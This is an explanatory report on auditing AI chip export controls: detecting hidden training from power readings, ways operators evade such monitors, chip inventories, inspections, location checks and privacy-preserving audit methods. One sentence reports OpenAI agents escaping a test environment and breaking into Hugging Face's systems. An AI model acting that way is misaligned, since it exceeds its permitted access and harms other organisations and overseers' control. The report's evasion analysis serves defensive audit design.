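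Training is harder to detect when a customer disguises it. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on more than 1,400 recordings of chip readings such as power and temperature. Of the 93 training jobs in their data, 59 were disguised. The classifier was about 98% accurate overall, but it detected the hardest disguise, which mixes small training updates into ordinary inference, only 43% of the time.

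The operator also controls the software that reports these readings, so it could replay readings from a harmless job, as Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They instead clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded the current in five-second samples. Their software told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen before, based on 930 recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the program updates the model.

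The researchers then tried four ways of disguising training. Their software caught at least 99% of cases for three of them, even when it had no examples of that disguise. For the fourth, which mixed small training updates into inference, it caught between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looked for the power dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so anyone using them would need more chips or more time, and either would show up in the bills.

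*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a monitor that records what permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything different, so the verifier doesn't have to guess what disguises a cheat might use. On one H200, the monitor detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But at that rate, monitors on all of Selat's 5,000 chips would raise about 13,600 false alarms a day.

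The initial recording is also a weak point. In one test, Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples of permitted work that set the alarm level. The monitor then missed one form of hidden training completely. It still caught ordinary training, so testing it afterwards with ordinary training wouldn't have revealed the problem. The auditor therefore has to control what runs on the chips while making the recording.

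Both experiments with current probes used a single chip, and Kimpson's model was tiny by today's standards. Nobody seems to have shown that the method works on a cluster of thousands of chips. Detecting training also wouldn't show whether a company had broken the terms of BIS's exception for recommender systems, since the company has to train its recommender anyway. Secure processors may eventually let customers prove such details of use without revealing their code. Until then, Selat's auditor can hardly offer more than the limited assurance in the scope statement.

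### Customers who split their work

Selat's records cover only what happens at Selat. If a customer divides a training run of 10²⁶ operations equally among 12 providers, each provider sees about 8% of the total, far below a warning level of 50%. The customer could also train for a month with one provider and then move the partly trained model to the next.

Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult in practice because few providers have enough chips. If a threshold is ten times the compute of today's models, a customer would need more than ten such providers to build the next generation unnoticed. That argument is weaker if training works well across many smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart worry that groups of around 5,000 chips, the size of Selat, could be combined this way.

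A provider can still look for signs that a customer is splitting a training run across providers. Heim and colleagues recommend recording the rate of computing as well as the total, because a customer that rents enough chips to pass a compute threshold in three months deserves attention even if it leaves after three weeks. Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves their clusters, so constant heavy traffic to another provider's machines would be suspicious. But a single transfer of a half-trained model would look much like the transfer of any other large file.

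The November rule has a similar gap. A restricted-country company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers. That is 11.1 million TPP at each, just under the threshold, and 33.2 million in total. Because the rule counts access at one data centre or at linked ones, all three providers might comply. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. Without this or a similar arrangement, the auditor of one provider should state that its totals cover only that provider.

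### Counting the chips

All these calculations assume that Selat has the 5,000 chips it says it has. Many chips have apparently gone missing elsewhere. The research group Epoch AI added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips and got a total equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. That is about a quarter of the compute that Epoch AI estimates China had legally imported or made itself.

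A good inventory lists each chip's serial number, server, rack and date of arrival. The auditor uses suppliers' invoices to identify the chips Selat received, removes those it sold, returned or scrapped, and compares the rest with the inventory.

Scrapped chips need particular attention because a provider could report a chip as broken when it has been diverted to China. Avellar and Grunewald cite a US computing centre that replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 advanced chips a year. At that rate, Selat would replace 22 or 23 a year. If it claims to have scrapped 200, the auditor should ask to see them, or at least the manufacturer's record of their return.

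*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a public register under which the last recorded owner would be responsible for a diverted chip, which would give every seller a reason to record a sale promptly. No such register exists yet, so the auditor has to reconstruct each chip's history from invoices, customs entries and delivery notes.

Checking all 5,000 serial numbers would take a long time, so the auditor checks a random sample. If 100 chips are missing, a sample of about 114 has a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If only 10 are missing, the auditor needs a sample of about 1,030 for the same chance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) applies the same calculation to a hypothetical world with 2.5 billion AI chips. Inspectors would have to examine 58,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching a violation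 that used 100,000 chips, and ten times as many to catch one that used 10,000. Sampling is therefore much more likely to detect the loss of a whole cluster than the theft of a few servers.

The auditor should pick some serial numbers from the list and look for them in the racks to find missing chips, then pick some chips in the racks and look for them on the list to find undeclared ones. Anyone can print a serial-number sticker, so for some of the sample the auditor should have the chip switched on and make it prove its identity with the secret key its manufacturer built in.

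### Visits and video

On-site inspection is the most established physical check. BIS already carries out some inspections, and Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Avellar and Grunewald rate visits as highly effective but too expensive to use everywhere. Before a visit, the inspector gets the inventory, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will be present. The inspector then checks the staff's identities on site, counts the servers, opens a few at random and confirms that they run.

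The 2026 Super Micro indictment alleges that the defendants deceived inspectors. An auditor should therefore never rely on a visit alone, and should ask who produced the other evidence. If one employee maintains Selat's inventory, rack map and asset database, the auditor should count them as one source. Baker and colleagues recommend combining evidence from chips, outside sensors and people, so that one successful deception doesn't defeat the whole system.

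Auditors can also inspect a data centre by video, which is cheaper than a visit. They can install fixed cameras, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear sites, or direct an employee who walks through the building with a camera. Avellar and Grunewald give both methods a medium rating, mainly because AI can now generate convincing live video. Auditors can make faking harder by asking the employee to do something unexpected, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code just sent by phone. Fixed cameras should sign their footage with a built-in key and stand within view of one another, so that anyone who tampers with one is filmed by another. The technique would need some adapting for data centres, and the IAEA's tamper-resistant cameras aren't on sale to the public.

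Under a newer proposal, BIS would name a chip's serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office. An owner whose chip is in China would struggle to meet the deadline. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, so an occasional request shouldn't disrupt them much. But nobody has tried this for export control, and the embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake chip.

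None of these methods will find a site that the auditor doesn't know about. The IAEA learned this in Iraq, where its inspections of particular facilities failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s.

### Are 70 inspections a month enough?

Aarne and Grunewald propose 70 inspections a month per million chips. This is meant to give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, provided that inspectors visit larger sites more often.

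To see how much depends on that condition, suppose each month's inspections cover a random share *p* of all chips, independently of the month before. The chance that six months of inspections all miss a particular chip is (1 − *p*)⁶. For a 95% chance of detection, this has to be 5%:

**(1 − p)⁶ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 0.39**

Inspectors would have to cover about 39% of the chips every month. For a million chips and 70 inspections, that is roughly 5,600 chips per visit, which is more than Selat has at all three sites together. The estimate can therefore hold only if most chips are in a few very large data centres. These invented distributions show how much the result changes:

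| Where the million chips are | Monthly inspections | Chance of detection within six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 sites with 1,000 chips each | 70 sites at random | 35% |
| 20 sites with 30,000 each and 400 with 1,000 each | All 20 large sites and 50 small ones | 82% |
| 20 sites with 40,000 each and 200 with 1,000 each | All 20 large sites and 50 small ones | 96% |

So the estimate is plausible if about four-fifths of the chips are in very large sites. AI chips tend to be concentrated there, though perhaps less so among the smaller overseas operators that BIS worries about.

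The average also overstates the chance of catching a smuggler who picks a small site, as a smuggler presumably would. In the last row, inspectors visit every large site each month, but a chip at a small site has only an 82% chance of detection. Inspectors could reach every site with fewer visits by using a fixed rota, but then an operator would know it was safe for months after each visit.

The calculation also assumes that an inspector who visits a site will notice a missing chip. In a building with 40,000 chips, an inspector who counts servers and opens a few of them could easily overlook one missing chip, and a dummy chip that fools the first inspector may fool the next five. The estimate is much more convincing for the loss of hundreds of chips than for the single chip it describes.

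The cost also depends on concentration. In the first row of the table, reaching 95% with random visits would take about 393 inspections a month, or $14 million a year at the $3,000 per visit that Aarne and Grunewald's estimate implies. This is nearly six times their figure of $2.5 million but still only about 0.03% of the price of the chips. Even if they are far too optimistic about the number of visits, inspections would be cheap compared with the chips they protect. It may be harder to find enough trained inspectors than to pay them.

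### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can also help to show where it is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method, which relies on trusted "landmark" servers at known places. A landmark sends the chip a fresh challenge, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the landmark measures how long the answer takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

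**Greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2**

If a chip in Johor replies to a landmark server in Singapore in 4 milliseconds, it is within 400 kilometres of that server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip isn't in China, but a slow reply shows very little because a busy network or an indirect route can delay the signal from a nearby chip.

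Someone who extracts a chip's secret key could defeat the method by having a computer in Johor answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart consider key extraction the main security risk. An attacker could also take over a landmark. Unusually fast private links can make a distant chip seem closer than it is if the landmark's operator assumes ordinary internet speeds, so the calculation should use the fastest speed that physics allows.

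Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s, and Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing its own version. They estimate that a landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million for the chips' software. Nvidia already has a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which covers more than 100,000 chips and which data centres can use to verify which chips they have and where they are. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas AI cloud providers to use the tool for Commerce Department audits.

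The Chip Security Act would go further by requiring a way to verify the location of exported US chips. The US Senate is considering whether to add it to the annual defence bill. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the bill would allow verification by site inspections or sworn company statements as well as by signals from the chips. A sworn statement relies on the owner's word, so the bill could change little if most companies chose that option. The US chip industry's trade association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable, but Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them.

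A location check doesn't show who is using a chip remotely, so Selat could pass one while renting every chip to a Chinese company. The check also works only on chips that respond to it, and whoever runs smuggled servers is unlikely to install tracking software on them. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* notes that Fleet Intelligence sends no data directly to Nvidia and can't find smuggled chips by itself. According to the same article, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte shipped servers with advanced Nvidia chips to a customer in Malaysia, and those servers were reportedly found in Shanghai.

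The auditor therefore has to compare the chips that respond with a list of every chip suppliers delivered. Some of those that don't respond will be in a warehouse or under repair. But if 4,950 of Selat's 5,000 chips respond from the right places, the inspector can spend the visit looking for the other 50.

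## Getting evidence without exposing trade secrets

The tests described so far would require Selat to show an outsider its customer files, bills, logs and network diagrams. Selat has good reasons to object to some of this, but a provider with something to hide can give the same reasons. The auditor therefore needs to protect real secrets without making it easy for a provider to withhold evidence.

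### Whose secrets they are

| Information | Whose secret | What someone could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer names and contracts | Selat's and its customers' | A rival provider could poach the customers |
| Capacity and utilisation | Selat's | Customers could bargain harder if they knew how many chips were idle |
| Prices | Selat's and its customers' | A rival could undercut each contract |
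| Cameras, network links and key storage | Selat's, and its customers' because these guard their models | A thief or hacker could plan a break-in |
| Customers' workloads | The customers' | A competitor could see what a developer is building |
| Suspected front companies, informants | The state's | A suspect could move its business before investigators arrive |

Even names can be sensitive. In an older case published on Justia, the US Commerce Department refused to identify holders of export licences. Its general counsel reasoned that the names, combined with other available information, could reveal competitively significant facts.

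An auditor may also learn a secret without asking for it. If a bill for $1.2 million covers 400 chips for 30 days, the customer paid about $4.17 per chip-hour. Selat could remove the dollar amounts from its bills, but then the auditor couldn't match the bills with bank statements.

Auditors need to take extra care with evidence about workloads when a customer competes with its cloud provider. For example, Google rents chips to Anthropic, and both companies sell AI models. If an auditor asked Google's staff to find out what Anthropic was running, the audit would give a competitor information it shouldn't have. Customers in this position should send evidence about their workloads directly to the auditor.

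### Four levels of access

The least Selat can offer is a summary. It might report that it has two restricted-country customers and that the larger one rents 500 chips. The auditor can compare these figures with other totals, but can't tell whether Selat classified its customers correctly. The summary also wouldn't show that both customers belong to one group.

In a supervised reading room, the auditor reads documents on a locked computer and leaves with notes but no files. This is enough to repeat an ownership check on a single customer, but to match thousands of bills against the scheduler's log, the auditor must be able to run programs on the room's computer. Selat also decides what goes into the room, so the auditor should first get an index of all the files and choose from that.

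An on-site review without copies lets the auditor work in Selat's live systems, pick any customer and question staff. But a second auditor can't repeat the work if Selat has since changed the logs. The first auditor can make such changes detectable by calculating a hash of each file and taking away only the hash. If BIS later demands the file, the hash will show whether Selat has altered it.

The terms of a visit can also limit what auditors find. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* gives the example of OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

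An auditor that gets full copies of the records, under a legal duty of secrecy, can run any test on them as often as it likes. It still can't tell from the copies whether Selat handed over all its records. The copies also create a target for hackers, since a firm that audits five providers would hold five customer lists.

The experiments in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* suggest that whether more data can make up for shallow access depends on what the auditor is looking for. More data and computing power helped more than deeper access in measuring bias in small AI models, but access to the model's internals mattered most in checking whether a developer had substituted false answers. These experiments tested models, but an auditor who suspects that Selat's summaries are false will probably also gain little from more summaries.

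### What the law keeps secret

Under US export law, the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* requires BIS to withhold from the public what it obtains through licence applications, required reports and enforcement work, unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. The Freedom of Information Act generally lets anyone request federal documents, but its Exemption 3 covers records that another statute tells an agency to withhold. Exemption 4 separately covers trade secrets and confidential business information.

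The same section lets BIS require and inspect records from anyone subject to the export law, with no exception for trade secrets. Congress and its audit office can get these records, and a committee can publish confidential ones if the full committee decides that withholding them is against the national interest. BIS must share relevant information with other agencies that enforce export law, and may share it with the rest of the government case by case.

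In August 2025, Congress added a requirement for a yearly report. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4815. Licensing*, the report must include the names of licence applicants and end users and the results of end-use checks. It appears to concern listed companies in arms-embargoed countries, so it would seldom cover a Malaysian provider.

These secrecy rules bind officials, so a licence condition or contract would have to impose the same duty on a private auditor. The EU's financial-sector law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), already covers some auditors. Its secrecy duty, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 55 Professional secrecy*, applies to people who work or have worked for the national regulators and to the auditors and experts those regulators hire. According to ISO Docs' *Article 55, Professional Secrecy, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, they may not disclose the information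 to any third party unless EU or national law allows it. The EU's freedom-of-information law also lets EU bodies refuse requests that would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

Selat also worries about its suppliers. The November rule requires them to collect records of customer checks, which may give some of Selat's customer information to companies that also supply its rivals. BIS's duty of secrecy doesn't cover those companies.

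Confidentiality rules can also obstruct regulators. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, which lets regulators disclose information only where "strictly necessary", a term the Act doesn't define. The post argues that companies can often block access just by asserting confidentiality. This is one commentator's reading, and Article 78 also states that confidentiality must not hinder enforcement. A licence condition could avoid the problem by requiring Selat to explain in writing why each item is secret, and to hand the item over while BIS decides how the auditor must handle it.

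### When privacy laws conflict

The 2024 US proposal on cloud customers showed how an audit can run into privacy law. In comments summarised in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, said the US Stored Communications Act bars providers from giving the government certain customer details without a subpoena or other legal process. CDT also warned that collecting so much data might breach the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

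Export law lets Commerce issue subpoenas, which would seem to answer the first objection. The second is harder. The GDPR restricts sending personal data out of the EU, and a foreign agency's order doesn't by itself justify a transfer. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign law enforcement without official approval, which could stop a Chinese parent company from sending its shareholder records to BIS.

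The GDPR restricts these audits less than it may seem to, because it protects people and not companies. A European customer can't use it to hide its company name or chip count, but it does cover data about directors, individual owners and account users. A local auditor can often examine that data in the country where it is stored and report only the conclusion, such as where the customer's parent company is headquartered.

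If the laws still conflict, a provider whose national law forbids disclosure could lose its supply of chips without having done anything wrong, because BIS's presumption against suppliers applies even when a data centre is unable to provide information.

### Running the check inside a secure processor

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area inside a processor. It encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read the data inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used one to test an AI model without showing the model to the auditor or the test to the developer. Their method has five steps:

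1. The sealed area starts from a published software image and creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one secret.
2. The processor signs an attestation, which contains the public key and a fingerprint of the software.
3. The developer and the auditor each compare the fingerprint with the software they agreed on, then use the public key to send in their data in encrypted form.
4. The software runs the test and releases a single combined result.
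5. The processor signs a second attestation that ties the result to hashes of the model and the test, and the software publishes it in a log.

The prototype ran a small language model on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 inside the sealed enclave, $2.61 on a comparable processor without an enclave, and $0.12 on a GPU. Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues think a finished version with a GPU could cut the overhead to about five times. The overhead would hardly matter to Selat, because comparing customer records with an ownership list takes very little computing.

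Both sides have to trust the hardware's maker. In the prototype that was Amazon, which would be a poor choice for auditing Amazon's own cloud. The two sides could run the check on several makers' hardware and compare the results, but then a flaw in any one of the processors could leak the data. Researchers have found attacks on such processors. The published protocol also leaves out the defence against replayed messages that a real audit would need.

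### Committing to the logs in advance

A log commitment stops a provider from rewriting its records after it learns what the auditor wants to see. Selat would hash each of the day's records with a random salt, then keep hashing the results in pairs until one value was left, called the root. Every night it would send the root to BIS, which couldn't read anything from it.

Months later, the auditor picks a record, and Selat hands it over with the neighbouring hashes needed to recalculate the root. For a day with 1,024 records, ten hashes are enough, and the other records stay secret. The root won't match if Selat has changed the record since the night it committed to it, but this check can't detect a record that was already false that night.

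Auditors could collect evidence that the provider doesn't write. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes devices that hash all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The auditor could later require that the data behind any hash be sent to a secure facility for checking. Passive optical splitters would let the operator confirm that only hashes had reached the auditor, so neither side would have to trust the other's processors. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

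This is only a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The operator would have to store all the data behind the hashes for as long as the auditor might ask for it. The design suits a company that serves its own AI model and can decrypt the traffic. Selat's customers may hold the only keys to their traffic, in which case Selat would need their help to decrypt it. The design also requires physical monitoring of the building, because a cable the auditor doesn't know about would have no device on it.

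### Proving a total without showing the parts

With an ordinary commitment, the auditor sees every record that Selat opens. A zero-knowledge proof would let Selat show that its records obey a rule without opening any of them. A simple version starts with a way of locking numbers that still allows the auditor to add them up. To lock a number *x*, Selat calculates:

**C(x) = gˣ × hʳ**

Here *g* and *h* are public values and *r* is a secret random number that hides *x*. The calculation uses a number system in which nobody can practically work backwards from the result. If Selat locks 400 with the random number *r* and 500 with *s*, multiplying the two locked numbers gives their locked sum:

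**C(400) × C(500) = g⁴⁰⁰⁺⁵⁰⁰ × hʳ⁺ˢ = C(900)**

Selat can then reveal the total of 900 and the sum of the random numbers, and the auditor can confirm the total without learning either part. Another step, called a range proof, shows that a locked number is below a limit without revealing the number. Ordinary computers can do this for thousands of customers.

Proving how a customer trained a model is much harder. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reviews earlier systems. One took about an hour to prove a single result from a model with 81 million parameters. Another took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A frontier training run needs millions of passes through a much larger model.

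One proposal is for the developer to commit to intermediate results during training and later prove only the steps an auditor picks. This would add an estimated 2% to 10% to the cost of training, excluding the cost of producing the proofs, and a working demonstration is estimated to be about 36 months away. Most of the extra cost would come from making the chips give identical results every time, which added 1.6% to 8.2% on eight H100s. Nobody has measured the full system. The proposal doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that activate only some of their parts at a time.

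Chips could also count their own operations. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, H100s already have operation counters, but these are meant for debugging and are weak against a dishonest operator. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors it. Together, the sealed chips could prove that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the exact figure, and they would erase their signing keys if someone opened the case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that such on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to be widely adopted. They would help with a limit on total operations but not with BIS's threshold, which is based on the number of chips.

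None of these proofs shows that the record is complete. If Selat left a customer out of its log, every hash would still match and every sum would still be right. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues raise the same problem for training, where, without an independent witness, a developer could commit to an invented run that was perfectly consistent. They therefore want an outside device to record the traffic between machines.

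Some cryptocurrency exchanges, including Binance, let customers check that the exchange's published total includes their balances. This works because customers want to be counted. A company from a restricted country that was secretly renting chips would have no reason to object if Selat left it out of the total.

### Checking the limit without the customer list

Suppose Selat won't show the auditor its customer list, and the auditor has to confirm that no restricted-country customer exceeded 12 million TPP, or 757 H100s. For simplicity, assume Selat's sites are linked. On the day in question, customers rent 4,100 of its 5,000 chips. The Singaporean company has 400 and the Thai company has 500.

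Selat would load its allocation log and its customers' registration numbers into a secure processor. The auditor would load a list of companies and their owners, which could include companies that BIS secretly suspects of being fronts. The program would match the two sets of data without showing either side the other's, then release four numbers: how many restricted legal entities exceeded the limit, how many restricted groups did, how many chips customers rented in total, and how many of those chips went to companies missing from the auditor's list.

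The answer would be zero for legal entities but one for groups, because the Singaporean and Thai companies share a parent and have 900 chips between them. If the auditor asked only about legal entities, the processor would sign a true but misleading answer.

Selat would need protection too. If the auditor loaded a list naming only one company, the number of chips rented by unlisted companies would reveal exactly how many that company rented. The two sides should therefore agree on a minimum length for the list, commit to its hash in advance, and allow only one run per audit period.

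Selat would use a log commitment and a zero-knowledge proof. Each day, it would commit to a record of each customer's chips, including a credential in which an issuer such as Meridian had signed the parent company's country and a code for the group. Selat would then prove that every signature was valid, that no restricted group had more than 757 chips, and that the records added up to 4,100 chips. Because one restricted group had 900, Selat couldn't produce the proof, and its failure would alert the auditor.

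| | Secure processor | Log commitment and zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor learns | Total chips rented, how many entities and groups exceeded the limit, and how many chips went to unlisted companies | Total chips rented, and whether Selat can prove that no restricted group exceeded the limit |
| Can BIS use a secret list of suspects? | Yes | Not in this version, because Selat needs all the data to make the proof |
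| What both sides must trust | The processor's maker and the program | The mathematics, the software and the credential issuer |
| Owners that could stay hidden | Those missing from the auditor's list or wrong on it | Those the issuer got wrong |
| Use that could stay hidden | Customers missing from the log, and the customers of resellers | The same |

Either method accounts for 4,100 chips. If inspectors have counted 5,000, the other 900 are more than enough for a hidden customer to exceed the limit. A customer on the list could also use some of them through an unrecorded account. The Thai company already has 500, so even when counting by legal entity, the auditor can rule this out only if:

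**500 + unexplained chips ≤ 757, so unexplained chips ≤ 257**

Selat would therefore have to use repair records and power readings from each rack to show that at least 643 of the 900 were idle, broken or in its own use. It would also have to account for the Penang reseller's 600 chips, since neither method shows who uses them.

Nobody seems to have tried either method on a cloud provider's customer records. The secure processor looks more practical for now, because the hardware is on sale and the auditor can bring its own ownership data. For an ordinary commercial audit, it would be cheaper to have an accountant read the list under a duty of secrecy, and the accountant would notice things the program wasn't written to check. The technical methods are most useful when customers distrust the government behind the auditor. Even then, once the program finds that a group is over the limit, the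 auditor has to see that group's contracts, because BIS can't judge a licence application without knowing who the customer is.

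## What changes when there are only a few firms to audit

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

The company that owns a chip doesn't always decide who uses it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that Meta has no cloud division and Microsoft rents some chips from smaller clouds and passes them on to its own customers. The rental business is a little less concentrated. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of the world market for cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Their combined share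 was 61%, compared with 63% a year earlier in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). These shares cover all cloud computing, of which AI services make up only about a third. Newcomers are also growing fast. SpaceX launched its cloud service this year and already has 3%, while CoreWeave has 2%, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026).

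A regulator worried about the largest training runs could therefore learn a lot from perhaps half a dozen audits. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. A regulator enforcing the November rule would need to audit more firms. If Google's 5 million H100s are a quarter of the total, the world has about 20 million. Subtracting the big five's 71% and the 5% or so that Chinese companies own leaves nearly 5 million, more than 6,000 times the number that crosses BIS's threshold. That remainder includes chips at Selat and similar providers. But a single country may have only a few such providers.

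### Totals that give a company away

Suppose Malaysia had three providers, with 60,000, 35,000 and (in Selat's case) 5,000 H100s, and a regulator published only the total, 100,000. The middle company could subtract its own 35,000 and learn that the other two have 65,000 between them. The largest therefore has at most 65,000, which is within 9% of its actual count. The middle company could get closer by guessing Selat's size from its buildings.

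Statistical offices use the p% rule to prevent this. Kinyon (2024), in *Best Practices and Challenges in Performing Disclosure Reviews*, explains how the US Energy Information Administration applies it. The agency withholds a total if the small contributors are too small to hide the largest one:

**Withhold the total if T − C₁ − C₂ < (p ÷ 100) × C₁**

*T* is the total, and *C₁* and *C₂* are the largest and second-largest contributions. The left side is 5,000. If *p* is 10, the right side is 6,000 and the regulator withholds the total. If *p* is 8, the right side is 4,800 and the regulator can publish. The rule uses the second-largest company because it can subtract the most from the total and so make the best guess.

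The agency keeps *p* secret because a company could use it to estimate a competitor's chip count. If the middle company knew that *p* was 8 and saw the published total, it would know that Selat had at least 8% as many chips as the largest company. It could then work out that the largest had no more than 65,000 ÷ 1.08, or about 60,200 chips, which is almost exactly the true number.

The rule assumes that each company knows only its own figure. If Selat and the middle company shared their figures, they could work out the largest company's figure exactly. Readers can also recover a withheld figure by subtraction, so withholding Johor's total achieves nothing if the regulator prints the national total and the figures for every other state. The regulator has to withhold at least one more figure, and choosing which one is hard enough in large tables that Kinyon's agency uses special software.

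Outsiders already use totals to estimate individual companies' chip purchases. Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers account for about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among named companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against the companies' capital spending. A total that passes the p% rule may therefore still reveal too much about a company whose investors watch it closely. But a provider also has a weaker case for keeping a number secret if outsiders can estimate it well.

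### Removing names, and what works better

Regulators often publish findings without naming the firms involved. In 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did this in a report on credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. According to Carrier Management (2013), the SEC reported that all the large agencies had failed to keep adequate records. There were only three large agencies, Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch, so readers could tell which firms the SEC meant.

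Blacking out one company's result can fail in the same way. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit US-listed companies. In February 2024 it published deficiency rates of 9.3% for PwC, 17% for Deloitte and 46.3% for EY, but redacted the fourth big firm's, as Brasseur (2024) reported. The fourth firm could only be KPMG. The combined rate for the four that year was 26%, so anyone with that figure could work out the missing one, assuming that inspectors examined about the same number of audits at each firm:

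**4 × 26 − 9.3 − 17 − 46.3 = 31.4%**

Delaying publication of audit findings protects some secrets better than others. The cloud market grew by 55% in a year, so last year's count of idle chips is of little use to a customer bargaining today. But a weakness in a building's security may still be there a year later, and delay also means that chip suppliers get warnings late.

Publishing a range protects current figures. If the regulator reported that Malaysia had between 50,000 and 150,000 H100s, the middle company could conclude only that the largest had at most 115,000. The public would also learn little, because 40,000 chips could disappear without changing the range. Some statistical offices add random noise instead. Kinyon worries that noise can hide real changes from one period to the next. It also seems a poor choice for audits, where readers want to compare a figure with a legal limit.

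A regulator can also publish figures with the companies' consent, but only if all of them agree. If the two larger providers consented and Selat refused, anyone could subtract their figures from the total and learn that Selat had exactly 5,000 chips. Companies with good results will also consent more readily, so a refusal will look like an admission of poor results.

It seems best to publish findings about each provider's conduct but keep figures such as chip counts and prices private. A regulator could, for example, report by name whether each provider traced the owners of its large customers before granting them access. US export law would normally keep even these findings secret, so BIS might do better to make consent to publication a condition of providers' licences.

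### Judging a provider that has no equals

The researchers in Gujarat could compare hundreds of factories, but an auditor of cloud providers might have only three to compare. If they refuse 2%, 3% and 12% of their large applicants, the third may have stricter reviewers, its salespeople may attract more dubious customers, or it may count withdrawn applications as refusals.

Statistics can't settle this. A common way to find suspicious results is to flag anything more than two standard deviations from the average. In a group of *n* companies, the furthest that any one can be from the average is:

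**(n − 1) ÷ √n standard deviations**

If auditors flag companies that are more than two standard deviations from the group's mean, they can never flag one in a group of three, because no company in a group that small can be more than 1.15 sample standard deviations from the mean, however unusual it is. The group needs at least six companies before a flag is possible.

The auditor therefore needs absolute criteria, which a provider meets or fails whatever its rivals do. For example, SEC examiners check whether each rating agency followed the law and its own written methods, which lets the agencies run different businesses. One agency failed for about five years to apply a required method to one company (SEC, 2025). However, the law bars the SEC from judging the quality of those methods, so an agency can pass by following a poor one. A regulator of compute should have the power to reject weak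 procedures. It could also give every provider the same 50 invented customer files, whose owners it already knows, and compare the scores.

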